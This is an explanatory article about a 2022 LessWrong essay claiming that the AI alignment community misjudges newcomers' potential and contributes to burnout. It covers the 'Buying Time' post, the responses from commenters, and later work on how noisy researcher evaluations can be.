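# "The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken": a 2022 LessWrong critique and its reception

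## What was the post, and what prompted it?

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* is a short essay about the people who work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A pseudonymous user, sudo, posted it on 13 November 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. An archive listing of that month's posts shows that it received 136 points (the balance of readers' votes for and against) and 68 comments. Sudo described their confidence as moderate and the title as deliberately provocative. They complain that the alignment community treats research ability as fixed and easy to measure, and that this contributes to burnout.

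The essay was a reply to *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (the "Buying Time post" from here on), which Akash, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen had published eight days earlier. They wanted a large share of alignment researchers to leave technical research for work that might delay dangerous AI. When Sudo came across this advice, they had, by their own account, been taking alignment seriously for about a year and were dropping out of Stanford with a plan to do something about it. In the archive's count, the two-minute reply got more points and comments than the 14-minute Buying Time post, which had 101 points and 45 comments.

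### The communities involved

LessWrong grew up around the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. The rationalist community is the social network that formed around the site. Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement whose members try to do the most good for their effort. By 2022 many of them had concluded that this meant working on AI, and the movement had become a main source of recruits and money for alignment. The alignment community is made up of people who work on alignment or hope to. In 2022 many of them lived in or near Berkeley, California, as did many rationalists.

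People and arguments moved easily between these groups. Akash and his co-authors put their post on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Sudo's post has a title about alignment, but it begins with burnout among Bay Area rationalists and then turns to what bothers Sudo about "the EA community". One commenter asked whether Sudo meant EA, technical AI safety researchers, rationalists, or the AI safety crowd in Berkeley, which the commenter thought of as very different groups.

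The alignment research field was tiny. On the EA Forum copy of the Buying Time post, the commenter Linch recalled an estimate of perhaps 300 alignment researchers, against maybe 30,000 people working on AI capabilities. Another commenter, Max Clarke, thought the people really pushing the frontier numbered more like 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities. These are guesses, but on either one, a proposal to move half of the researchers applied to at most a few hundred people, and many of them would have read it.

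Money was also about to get tighter. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had financed the FTX Future Fund, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Zoe Williams describes the fund in *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary 7th Nov 13th Nov 22* (2022) as a major EA funder since that February. The fund's team resigned, and grantees still waiting for payment were unlikely to get it. A commenter under sudo's post called the fund a big source of money for AI safety projects and expected alignment funding to be much scarcer for at least the next few months.

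### The case for buying time

A few months before they wrote, Akash, Jimenez and Larsen had nearly always encouraged technical people to work directly on the core problems of alignment. They had since changed their minds. They wanted more time because they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, within five to fifteen years. They also thought alignment was hard and that existing approaches were unlikely to work.

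They used "buying time" to mean work that delays dangerous AI or makes laboratories more careful, so that alignment research has more time to succeed. Some of this work is outreach, such as talks with researchers and leaders at the big AI companies. Some is research, such as papers that demonstrate a theoretical worry in a real system, and a project led by Beth Barnes to build tests for dangerous models, which might persuade a company to hold one back. They thought a delay just before someone deploys such a model was worth more than the same delay earlier.

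Part of the argument for trying to buy time is that if dangerous AI arrives a year later, every alignment researcher gets an extra year. On the EA Forum, a commenter called Emrik worked out the break-even point. An average member of a field of 300 contributes about 0.3% of the work done in any period, so someone who tries to buy time instead breaks even by delaying AI by 0.3% of the time they put in, or a little over a day for each year of effort. Linch was not convinced, because asking people to hold off on building AI goes against their interests and presumably gets harder the more of them there are. Emrik later added a note that they had become substantially less optimistic about the idea. Akash and his co-authors roughly estimated that an hour of a researcher's time yielded between 1.5 and 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, though they were already revising that estimate.

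The other part, which sudo objected to, is about ability. The three authors believed that results in technical alignment research are more heavy-tailed than results in buying time. In a heavy-tailed field, a few people produce most of the value. If alignment research is like that, most people in it add little however hard they work, but many of them could do solid good by buying time.

The two parts reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 300 researchers produce 90% of the value. Each of the other 270 then produces less than 0.04% of the total, and would break even by delaying AI by about three hours per year of effort. Each of the top 30 would need to delay it by eleven days. So the advice to switch applies to low-ranked researchers, provided they are about as good at delaying AI as anyone else. Much of the criticism of the Buying Time post challenged that assumption.

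A chart near the top of the post makes the same point, plotting impact against percentile with one curve for technical alignment research and one for buying time. The authors called it a rough approximation and noted that both curves should dip below zero, since either kind of work can do net harm. They granted that buying time might also be heavy-tailed, though less so than technical research. Clarke thought the low end of the buying-time curve needed very wide error bars, extending well below zero, and that the horizontal axis should show social rather than technical competence.

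They also gave an example of who could do what, using the median participant in SERI MATS, a mentored training programme for new alignment researchers (now just MATS). Such a person, they thought, could plausibly

- write something like the paper on goal misgeneralisation by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which shows an AI agent that appears to learn one goal and has in fact learned another;
- explain the difficulties of alignment more clearly and compellingly than existing material does;
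- run good outreach and coordination events.

The authors did not expect the same person to devise a new research agenda, make a major conceptual advance, or make progress on "heuristic arguments", a mathematical approach to explaining what a neural network does without a full proof. They offered this as their impression and cited no data on what past participants went on to do.

The authors recommended that about 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from the 20% or so they believed were doing so. For community-builders, who recruit and support new researchers, they suggested 20–40%, up from about 10%. Some comments cite different numbers because the authors edited the post. On 7 November the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit quoted a version in which they put the share of researchers working directly on alignment at 80% and proposed an even split between that work and buying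 time. Williams's summary, published on 16 November, already has 40–60%, so the edit was made between those dates, and sudo could have read either version. The figures used here are from the later version, though the recommendations in both are much the same.

The authors wrote that people with promising ideas about the core of the problem should carry on. They were most excited to move people who had no promising ideas even after years of trying, or who felt they had received substantial signals that they were worse than others at thinking about alignment.

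In the same passage, they admitted that feedback in alignment research is poor. They thought it relatively easy to tell which junior researchers were in the top 10–20%, but found it extremely hard to tell who within the top tenth would end up among the few who produce most of the value. Neither judgment covers the middle of the range, where the line would fall if ability alone decided which half of the field should switch.

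### Habryka's objection

The comment that sudo singled out came from Oliver Habryka, who led the team that runs LessWrong. He thought the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the advice. He worried about large numbers of inexperienced people working to buy time, though he said such work was among the top candidates for what he himself should be doing.

Some of his reasons concern the outside world. He argued that telling people how powerful AI will become mostly makes them want to help build it, so outreach can bring dangerous AI closer. General concern about safety may also turn into a fight over who controls the technology. Talented people had already joined AI companies to gain influence there, and he thought this had mainly sped up progress towards general AI. He also thought that attempts to win over machine-learning researchers had made the arguments fit the form of the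 field's papers and left many readers confused about what would make an AI safe.

His other reasons are about what persuasion does to the people who practise it. People seeking political power are always tempted to exaggerate or lie, and he expected that giving in would drive away people of high integrity. He thought a community that spent most of its time on something like political advocacy would "very quickly go insane". He also thought that young people in particular should not spend their first few years in the field convincing others, because that is a terrible setting for working out what is true.

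Habryka called all this a quick rant, and most of it is his reading of recent history, stated without much evidence. The Buying Time post had already warned that many of its proposals carried serious risks and would work only if people executed them extremely well. A week later, a follow-up called *Ways to buy time* quoted a passage of the comment, attributed it to Habryka, and agreed with many of his concerns, while still expressing excitement about more people considering the work.

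Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, wrote under that follow-up that he had asked at least 19 people to make the case to him for working on AI alignment, and only two gave an argument that he did not find clearly flawed. Shah was the only judge and did not say how he had chosen the people, so the result is weak evidence, though it is consistent with Habryka's fear about large-scale outreach. Shah concluded that a few people could do such outreach well but that hundreds could not.

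Sudo endorsed Habryka's comment, writing that he had covered the "object level problems pretty well", meaning the practical consequences of the advice, and that they wanted to raise something more delicate. Sudo went on to attack the habit of ranking people, without mentioning that Habryka also ranks people by talent in his comment. Habryka expected most harm from people outside "the top percentiles of thinking about AI", drew his own graph of payoff by percentile of talent to replace the one in the post, and guessed that some people around the 70th percentile should work harder on buying time.

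## What does the post argue, and is the argument sound?

Sudo begins with burnout, though they have little evidence about it. They write that the Bay Area rationalist community "apparently" has a burnout problem. They have heard that it is pretty bad and have no idea whether it is worse than among people in general, but they suspect that burnout takes an unusually unhealthy form there.

In the next paragraph, sudo describes crying one night because they expected AI to destroy humanity's future soon, and says they had thought hard about their strengths. When a commenter urged them to get a second opinion about leaving Stanford, sudo answered that they had made the decision offline long before and were not relying on LessWrong for career advice.

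A few days after that night, they read the Buying Time post. They sympathised with the gloom and the wish to rethink priorities, but wrote that the "central flaw" was that "actually, people can improve at things". In a copy of *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* stored in 2024, that sentence refers to "Akash+Olivia+Thomas's argument". A copy from late 2025 has "the argument in the Buying Time post" instead, but the criticism is the same.

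Sudo closes by writing that "it's not hubris to believe in yourself" and asking members of the community to encourage bigger bets and stop collecting credentials as a way to convince fellow EAs that they have a chance.

Sudo does not number their claims, but the argument comes down to this:

1. The community tells people to stay in alignment research only if their ability is above a set level (the "threshold rule" from here on).
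2. One year of research is weak evidence of how good someone will eventually be.
3. People can improve more than the community assumes.
4. Constant hints that you are not good enough, and cannot become so, are probably a large cause of burnout.
5. So the community should encourage people to attempt more.

Of these claims, sudo argues only for the one about a year of research, reasoning in a single sentence that after a year there are almost certainly ways to improve that the person has not tried. They assert that the community applies the threshold rule and underrates people's capacity to improve. They call the claim about burnout a hypothesis and add that they do not mean it is the only cause. They do not defend the recommendation separately.

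Sudo does anticipate the reply that fixed, measurable ability exists and is called *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Sudo asks readers who would say this to consider how well *g* really predicts the things they care about, but doesn't take the point further.

### Did the Buying Time post set a threshold?

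Sudo paraphrases two views but puts them in quotation marks. The first is the threshold rule, "you're an X% researcher, and if X>Y, then you should stay in alignment", under which anyone else should do something different. In the second, which comes a little later, an unnamed speaker claims to be able to tell after a year how good a researcher you will be.

One commenter objected that the Buying Time post "did not make a blanket statement" telling bad alignment researchers to stop, and pointed out that some of the work it recommended was itself technical research. The commenter also asked why sudo thought Buying Time denied that people can improve.

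The text is closer to the paraphrase than this objection suggests, because it sets both a threshold and a time limit. Larsen, Akash Wasil and Jimenez wrote that after someone has spent a while trying to solve alignment (their example is 6–12 months), it is often easy to tell whether that person has a reasonable chance of being "at the tail", among the few researchers who produce most of the value. They wrote that people who are somewhat likely to reach the tail should carry on and "other people should buy time". Here too, Sudo may have read an earlier wording.

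Sudo's version is harsher in a few ways. Larsen and colleagues asked only that people have some chance of getting to the top, not that they be at a given percentile. They wanted roughly half of the field to stay, so "somewhat likely" must cover a lot of people. They also claimed less foresight than sudo's unnamed speaker does, since ruling out people with no reasonable chance is easier than predicting how good each person will be.

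They also sorted people by kind of skill as well as by level. They thought technical alignment research needs people who can come up with and formalise new ideas, work with little guidance and put up with being confused for long periods, while buying time needs people who can strengthen existing ideas, design experiments and communicate well. This part of the post is less discouraging, since readers learn that they may be better at something else. A commenter on that post thought the skills listed for buying time looked like what anyone needs for research, especially experimental machine learning, and that it would be pretty bad if the people strongest in that area stopped doing alignment research.

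Like Sudo, another commenter under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* saw thresholds in the Buying Time post. This commenter had found it "sort of crazy" that the post seemed to use them to divide people into types, when one person can do more than one thing. But a reader of the Buying Time post complained that it added no useful insight into who should be buying time, which suggests that it gave no clear rule.

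The paraphrase is a fair but blunt summary of that one numbered point, and it leaves out most of the qualifications elsewhere in the post. The quotation marks were a mistake, because a reader who does not follow the link will assume somebody wrote those words.

### Can people improve, and does it matter?

Larsen and colleagues never wrote that people cannot improve, and their argument does not depend on that claim. If every alignment researcher became twice as good, the same few people would still produce most of the value, and the case for moving the others would be as strong as before. Improvement weakens the threshold rule only if it changes the ranking, so that some people who are near the bottom after a year later end up near the top.

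A commenter who defended the idea that people differ suggested a model in which everyone has a "talent coefficient" for each skill, which sets how fast they improve with practice. The commenter put their own at 0.1 for basketball and 1 for drawing, so an hour of drawing practice gains them ten times as much skill as an hour of basketball. Everyone can improve in this model, but the gaps widen among people who practise equally. The commenter added that enjoying something matters more than the coefficient, because it decides how many hours you put in. This partly supports sudo's argument, since enjoyment and effort can change who is ahead. Still, the commenter thought that some people would struggle so long with alignment research that it made no sense as a career.

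Sudo's claim about one year of research is easier to defend. It can be true even if nobody ever improves, because a year may be too short to show how good someone is in a field where results are rare.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one newcomer in ten is strong, that ability never changes, and that each year a strong researcher has a 40% chance of producing a notable result and an ordinary one has a 10% chance. If a newcomer produces no notable result in the first year, the chance that they are strong falls only from 10% to about 7%. Dropping everyone who had no notable result in their first year would drop 60% of the strong researchers. After five years without one, the chance that a newcomer is strong is below 2%, so dropping them is much less likely to lose a strong researcher.

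The commenter with the talent coefficients gave some support for this, all of it second-hand. They had heard from researchers that less than six months of work is hard to evaluate and that one to two years is more realistic. They also reported that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has trained others, thinks people have about five years of bad ideas to get through before they start having possibly good ones. If Wentworth is right, strong and weak newcomers will both have produced mostly bad ideas after a year, so an assessor would have to tell them apart by something other than results.

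Turning away someone who would have become a strong researcher is a false rejection, and heavy tails make the loss large. Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that researchers at the tail are more than 50–100 times as valuable as the median researcher. If the ratio is 50 and the field has 300 people, with the same made-up mix of strong and ordinary researchers, someone known to be ordinary would break even by delaying AI by about five hours for each year of effort. A newcomer whose first year produced no results still has a 7% chance of being worth 50 ordinary researchers, which raises the break-even delay more than fourfold, to about 22 hours. Uncertainty about ability therefore makes switching to buying time harder to justify, although 22 hours is still not much if the newcomer is any good at it.

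Other critics doubted that they would be. Commenting on Akash's EA Forum copy, Emrik argued that buying time depends on social influence, which tends to go to people who already have it, so results might in some cases be more heavy-tailed than in research. Kulveit thought that anyone the post could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the more ambitious kinds of buying time. These objections would apply even if everyone could measure research ability perfectly, so there is a good case that the central flaw is the one Emrik and Kulveit raised, not the one sudo did.

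Sudo's own belief that time is short also limits how much improvement can help, and so weakens the case for waiting to see who improves. If newcomers need five years to start having good ideas, the 5 to 15 years that Larsen and colleagues allowed would leave them between zero and ten useful years.

### From discouraging to mistaken

Much of the post is about how the threshold rule feels. Sudo calls it deeply discouraging and writes that "the vibes are deeply off". Sudo also claims that no other productive community does this, but commenters cited medicine and the military as counterexamples. None of this bears on whether the advice is correct, since accurate advice can be discouraging.

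One commenter made this objection directly. They accepted that it is not nice to hear that you might not be good enough, but argued that if some people truly are not, their effort does not help to solve alignment, and the niceness of the situation "has little bearing on how effective the protocols are". They also said that the call for bigger bets and fewer credentials might be right or wrong, but that the post gave them little reason to think it was right.

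Sudo upvoted the comment and called these critiques legitimate, but restated the claim. Sudo felt strongly that most people can improve much more than expected, largely because most people do not try very hard to improve. They also thought that EAs are "severely overconfident in our ability to gauge people's potential" and often talk in ways that spread this overconfidence.

The point about overconfidence is much stronger than anything in the post. It depends on whether a judgment is accurate rather than on anyone's feelings, so it gives people who care only about results a reason to worry. If assessors are often wrong about who could reach the tail, they will turn away people the threshold rule is meant to keep, and the rule will fail by its own standard.

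The part about effort is weaker. If most people don't try hard to improve, that is a reason to think they could get much better, but also a reason to expect that they won't unless something changes. An assessor who predicts that an average newcomer will remain average may well be right. Still, sudo's point supports teaching people how to improve before judging them, which is a different proposal from telling them to believe in themselves.

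To show that EAs are overconfident, assessors would have to record, after 6 or 12 months, how likely they thought each newcomer was to become a strong researcher. Years later, people who had not seen those predictions would judge the newcomers' work. If the newcomers given a 5% chance succeeded 20% of the time, sudo would be right. The difficult part would be including people who were discouraged, because many of them leave and nobody finds out what they would have done. An assessor who wrongly turns people away may therefore never learn of the mistake. Nobody in the thread had a record of such predictions, only anecdotes, such as one commenter's admission that they had misjudged people's aptitude in both directions.

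### Burnout and bigger bets

The burnout hypothesis is plausible, but the post contains almost no evidence for it. Sudo does not know whether burnout is unusually common among rationalists, so there may be nothing special to explain. Sudo's own story fits fear about the end of the world at least as well, because they were crying about it some days before they read the Buying Time post. Another commenter thought the two causes worked together, with people feeling both that nothing matters except preventing catastrophe and that they are not good enough to prevent it. Causation could also run the other way, since exhausted people may be quicker to hear a hint that they are not good enough. A useful test would compare people who expect dangerous AI equally soon but differ in how often others have told them that they fall short.

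Even if the hypothesis is true, the recommendation does not follow from it alone. Encouraging more people to attempt alignment research may spare some of them one kind of discouragement, but it may also expose others to years of failure at work they believe is urgent. The effect on burnout depends on how many succeed and how easily the rest can leave.

The complaint about credentials also conflicts with the rest of the argument. Funders and employers have to choose between applicants, and if a year of alignment research is weak evidence of ability, they have more reason to look at degrees and past jobs. Sudo does not suggest an alternative. One commenter suggested more work trials, in which an applicant does a sample of the job, and applicants being less distressed when a trial does not lead to an offer.

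### Which community?

The limited evidence of burnout concerns rationalists in the Bay Area. The threshold rule comes from three people writing about alignment researchers. The complaint about credentials is about EAs, and so is the charge of overconfidence in sudo's reply. Elsewhere, sudo refers only to "our community". One commenter asked which group sudo meant, and also did not understand why sudo thought the Buying Time argument was flawed.

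The groups overlapped enough in 2022 that sudo may well have encountered all of this in the same few places. But the habit of ranking people could be much more common among EAs who recruit for alignment than among researchers, or much stronger in Berkeley than elsewhere. A commenter from Germany had not been aware of any explicit message about falling below a threshold, and thought distance might be the reason.

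## What did the commenters dispute?

### Who gets turned away elsewhere

Sudo had written that no other productive community applies a threshold rule. One commenter under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* thought many do, citing medicine and the US military. Poor marks in organic chemistry or a weak entrance exam score will keep you out of medicine, and even medical graduates cannot practise without an internship. The military spends decades weeding out people who will not become generals. The commenter thought all of these systems were broken because they filter badly, but did not object to filtering itself. They added that bad alignment work can do real harm and that most of it happened outside institutions with well-defined filters, so people should try to improve but also filter themselves to some extent.

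Another commenter agreed that filtering matters, but said other fields are less open about it. They had heard "you might not be smart enough" less often in every other community they had been in, including very selective ones, where people at least act as if anyone can grow. They guessed that too many newcomers encounter this attitude and rule themselves out too readily.

This supports a narrower version of sudo's claim and shows the problem with asking people to filter themselves. Unlike a student who fails organic chemistry, a newcomer who gathers from a few conversations that they are below the bar hasn't been tested against a known syllabus and pass mark. The people who leave may be the ones who take discouragement to heart, not the weakest. One commenter read 80,000 Hours, an EA careers site, in 2017 and thought they were obviously unqualified for alignment, but was glad to have ignored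 that impression.

Another commenter suggested that the field might filter so hard because, if nobody can teach a skill, the only way to get skilled people is to look for them. The commenter's example was that Yudkowsky had written the Sequences and there was still no second Yudkowsky. The commenter added that this strategy makes sense when results are heavy-tailed. An army should search much harder for exceptional generals if each is worth 1,000 good ones than if each is worth three. Someone else disliked the trope about a second Yudkowsky and asked how anyone would recognise one.

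An invented example shows how much the ratio matters. Of 100 newcomers, 10 will become strong researchers. After a year, an assessor passes 7 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, so the 75 who fail include 3 of the strong ones. An ordinary researcher's work counts as one unit.

| Value of a strong researcher | Average value of the 25 who pass | Average value of the 75 who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1.6 | 1.1 |
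| 50 units | 14.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 units | 281 | 41 |

The middle row uses the low end of the range that "Buying Time" gives as plausible. The commenter is right about scarce places. If there is money for only 25 people, the assessment raises the value of each place by about 30% over random selection in the top row and nearly triples it in the bottom row.

But the average value of the rejected newcomers also rises as the tail gets heavier. In the bottom row, their average is 41 times the value of an ordinary researcher, because the group includes 3 strong people who are each worth 1,000 ordinary researchers. A heavy tail is a good reason to rank people for scarce places, but it doesn't justify telling everyone who is rejected to give up.

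That changes if weak work does harm, as the commenter who brought up medicine feared. In the bottom row, the 72 people who fail cancel out the 3 strong ones if each does about 42 units of damage. With a ratio of 50, about two units each is enough. The case for keeping people out therefore depends heavily on how much damage a mediocre researcher does, which nobody in the thread estimated.

### Two people's experience

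One commenter described themselves, in sudo's terms, as a former X% researcher with X below Y. They wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. They suspected they would have been better off if they had read in the field's resources that people below Y should not try, though they were not sure they would have believed it. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and they wanted the community to keep stating the threshold rule so that others would suffer less. They also wanted more career advice written for the reader's own benefit. They wrote that guides to ordinary jobs help you earn good money and avoid burning out, while resources on AI safety careers are also meant to benefit "the whole EA project".

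The other testimony came from the commenter who admitted to misjudging people in both directions. In 2015 they attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. A senior person there told them that they were probably not smart enough to work on alignment, and in particular not good enough at maths. They had avoided maths at school, but by then they had been studying it and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them to keep going. In 2017 the person who had discouraged them admitted being wrong. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, tells a matching story about his own first CFAR workshop. The two accounts probably describe the same event.

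The two anecdotes show that some people stay too long and that some senior people write off newcomers whom they later think well of, but they don't show how often either mistake happens. In the invented group, 18 ordinary people pass and 3 strong people fail, so even a fairly good assessment would produce six people like the first commenter for every one like the second. Both stories are also incomplete. The second commenter added that they had not yet done much impressive alignment research, "so we'll see". Someone asked the first commenter whether they had stopped because they could not get funding or a job, or because they worried about not being good enough. If they stopped for lack of money, a warning about their ability would not have addressed the problem.

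One person who replied to the first commenter was sympathetic but still thought that having more people try and fail was better than telling people not to try. The disagreement is partly about who bears the losses when people fail. If 100 people try and 10 succeed, the field gains 10 researchers, and most of the losses fall on the other 90 people.

The second commenter also worried that careless dismissals lead newcomers to ask "does someone high status think I can do it?" instead of whether they can do it. That is a bad question to organise a career around if the high-status person may change their mind within two years. Sudo touches on this worry only in the complaint about credentials. The commenter advised trying lots of things and failing fast, because the best predictor of whether someone can do a thing is seeing them do it. They also cautioned against reading too much into failure,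 since an unhappy job or a PhD programme can make able people seem much less competent.

### Talent, time and hobbies

The "talent coefficient" model, in which people learn each skill at their own rate, was a reply to the commenter who objected to dividing people into types. That commenter accepted that people are better or worse at learning different things, but denied that anyone therefore has to choose between technical research and buying time. They thought that, on the margin, people working to buy time should spend more time thinking about the technical problem.

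The defender of talent coefficients answered that this sort of research takes something close to a career, or at least a serious hobby kept up for years. Someone replied by asking how anyone would know that without testing it, and whether a five-year hobby wouldn't be better than a two-year career. One commenter thought it hard but not impossible to fit 10,000 hours of deliberate practice into a hobby. If research skill needs anything like that many hours, a five-year hobby would take 40 hours a week with two weeks off a year, which is a second full-time job. At ten hours a week it would take 19 years, and the Buying Time post expected less time than that to be left.

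The two sides ended up fairly close. Both thought that pushing yourself into this work is fraught and that you are unlikely to get anywhere new without a lot of effort. The defender was happy for people to try it for a month, but the objector still thought it stupid to cut off exploration because someone is the wrong type, and doubted that the field had adequately tested having brilliant people from distant disciplines, such as psychology or animal behaviour, think seriously about alignment.

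Part of this dispute rests on Wentworth's figure of five years of bad ideas, which the defender reported second-hand. Two months earlier, in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), had called that figure an impression based on "very limited data". He had noticed that philosophers tend to get through the bad ideas unusually fast, which gives the objector some support.

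Wentworth also thought that training could shorten the process. He had taught about a dozen people in MATS that summer, and he tentatively thought the programme had saved the median participant about three years. Participants argued over one another's plans and changed projects often. They spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections and a third day learning to predict Yudkowsky's.

If Wentworth is right, the skill can be taught, and the field does not have to rely on finding outliers. His training would also be much better evidence than anything in the post for sudo's claim that people can improve. The evidence is thin, though, because Wentworth ran the training and judged the results himself. He went by how mature the participants' project ideas seemed to him, after they had spent two days learning what he would object to.

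Other people disputed what Wentworth counted as a bad idea. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Under his post, the commenter evhub thought these were reasonable directions, though whole research topics rather than solutions. Quintin Pope thought that the alignment community dismisses potentially useful ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons. When experienced people disagree about which ideas are bad, a first-year assessment partly measures whether the newcomer agrees with the assessor. Wentworth was aware of this danger and wrote that he gave his trainees very little direct feedback so that they would not get used to deferring to him.

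Wentworth's post also argues against simply backing everyone. He wrote that most newcomers start with the same few ideas, so funding many of them does not amount to making very different bets. He was replying to people who reason that funders cannot pick winners and should therefore make lots of different bets. His point is also a problem for sudo's call for bigger bets, unless somebody helps newcomers get past their first idea. Wentworth wanted to fund newcomers with the goal of helping them do so.

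### Duty and dread

One commenter divided newcomers who do not seem good enough yet by motive. Some are excited about alignment and will stick with it for years, while others are doing it out of "a vague sense of obligation". The commenter could imagine the excited group improving, and was glad for them if they found the work fulfilling, but worried about the second group, whom existential angst was driving into careers that did not suit them. This test is in one respect easier to apply than the threshold rule, because people can usually tell whether they enjoy something long before they can tell how good they will become.

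One commenter disputed that the obligation was vague, and traced burnout to two beliefs, that the world will still burn and that you are not good enough. If you hold the first, you see a day off with your family as a betrayal of the future. If you also hold the second, you think you may be distracting the researchers who could prevent the catastrophe. Leaving for other work doesn't help, because the first belief makes that work seem meaningless.

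Sudo's account of burnout includes only the second belief. If the commenter is right, the encouragement sudo wanted would remove that belief but may strengthen the other, since people who come to believe they could help save the world have even less excuse to rest. The Buying Time post, which sudo found so discouraging, might do some of these people good by offering them another way to help.

One commenter answered the description of the trap by quoting a short story by Yudkowsky, in which a character says it is self-indulgent to think "I am responsible for the whole world", even if it is true. A commenter who also valued enthusiasm questioned the case for buying time. They asked what alignment research had accomplished in the six months since May 2022, and wrote that if the answer was very little, another six months of the same would not be worth much. They thought it would be a tragedy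 to turn away people who really wanted to work on the problem for the sake of "efficiency".

### The cult objection

One critic said that sudo's belief in doom probably came from the community sudo called broken, and asked whether that community was "broken in just the right ways" to be correct. The critic also asked whether sudo would have reached the same conclusion by studying deep learning and neuroscience instead of reading LessWrong, and said that experts in the relevant subjects found this conclusion laughable.

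Sudo's position is consistent, because a community can misjudge newcomers and still be right about AI. But if the people around sudo learned their views from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sudo also accused EAs of severe overconfidence about how good a newcomer will become, yet shared the community's bleak view of what AI will do to the world, which is surely harder to predict.

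Another commenter replied that plenty of experts were concerned. They cited a survey of researchers who had published at top machine-learning conferences, whose median estimate of existential risk from humans failing to control AI was 10%, and a second survey with a median of 2% for extinction-level outcomes. They granted that these estimates were a long way from sudo's despair. The critic then narrowed the claim, saying that they were concerned too, at lower probabilities, but dismissed as laughable a specific story, associated with Yudkowsky, in which AI takes off suddenly and alignment fails.

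Another objection was that the experts might not be independent. If their worries came from the same circle of writers, their answers could not show that the circle was right. The critic agreed, but pointed out that selection works in both directions, because people who think the risk is low are more likely to build AI.

Larger surveys since then have produced similar medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports on 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives a median of 5% for human extinction or something like it, and 10% on one of the four versions of the question. Individual answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses 1,321 answers to one version and finds a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

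Critics have questioned who answered the survey and what it asked. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about 20,000 people were invited, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer.

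A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggested little concern about existential threats. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something nearer.

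In May and June 2026, a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This outcome differs from extinction, and it excludes a future in which humans survive but lose control.

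The typical expert does not consider the danger laughable, but is far less pessimistic than sudo. A median estimate doesn't show whether the experts reached their views independently. To find out, someone would have to ask them where they first encountered the argument and what persuaded them.

Sudo did not want to discuss any of this and called the subject irrelevant to the post. When a commenter suggested that Sudo might have been brainwashed, Sudo replied that they had thought about it carefully for a long time and would not abandon their own reasoning because a stranger thought they were in a cult. Someone else suggested asking about groupthink and confirmation bias instead, since arguments over what counts as a cult tend to be unproductive. This one turned into an argument about the word "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places in the alphabet. LessWrong users had adopted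 it about a decade earlier to keep the site out of search results for cults, and one commenter said that a secret word was much more cult-like than a few search results.

Sudo was right that the threshold rule can be good or bad advice whatever AI does. The belief in doom matters more to sudo's decision to leave Stanford. A commenter who worked in machine learning advised against leaving. They thought a degree would give sudo prestige and more freedom to choose a future, and that wanting a drastic change could be a symptom of something else, such as depression or being tired of the subject.

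One commenter asked whether a fantastic programmer without an elite degree could get a job in alignment. Someone replied that attending an elite college has little to do with the ability to contribute, but that jobs were very uncertain after the FTX Future Fund's collapse. When jobs are that uncertain, a degree can be a useful fallback even if it proves nothing about talent, and sudo does not address this when complaining about credentials.

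After learning that sudo had already decided, the commenter accepted that it was sudo's life. The commenter still said that leaving university for what sounded like machine-learning research raised "major red flags", but acknowledged that there might be a golden opportunity behind it. The commenter then wished sudo luck and received a heart in reply.

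## Has the community changed in the ways the post asked for?

### Judging people early

The clearest response to sudo's complaint about early, overconfident judgments came three months later, in February 2023. Lawrence Chan, then on the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, which lists sudo's post as related work. Chan had met people who gave up on AI safety after a training programme rejected them, and far too many who were scared to apply for any technical job after one bad conversation with a top researcher.

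Chan's main explanation is that assessors have very little information. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI PhD spend around ten minutes on each application, he wrote, and even a full day of interviews covers only a few hours of material. Good judgment about research ideas hardly shows on paper. Candidates can look much worse than they are because they are nervous, or much better because they happened to practise a similar coding problem the week before. Chan had also heard of a strong candidate whom an organisation rejected because of a clerical error and later hired for the same job.

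He thought first impressions at parties and conferences were even worse, because they reward charm and preparation. A senior researcher pressed for a verdict may also rely on the base rate and tell almost anybody "you probably won't be a great researcher." Self-assessments go wrong because you know about all your own failures but mostly hear about other people's successes, and because the things you do well feel too easy to count.

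He advised people to stop reading too much into limited evidence and to gather more by applying to programmes they expect to reject them and trying research they think they can't do. He thought most people should be more ambitious, though he warned that some need the opposite advice.

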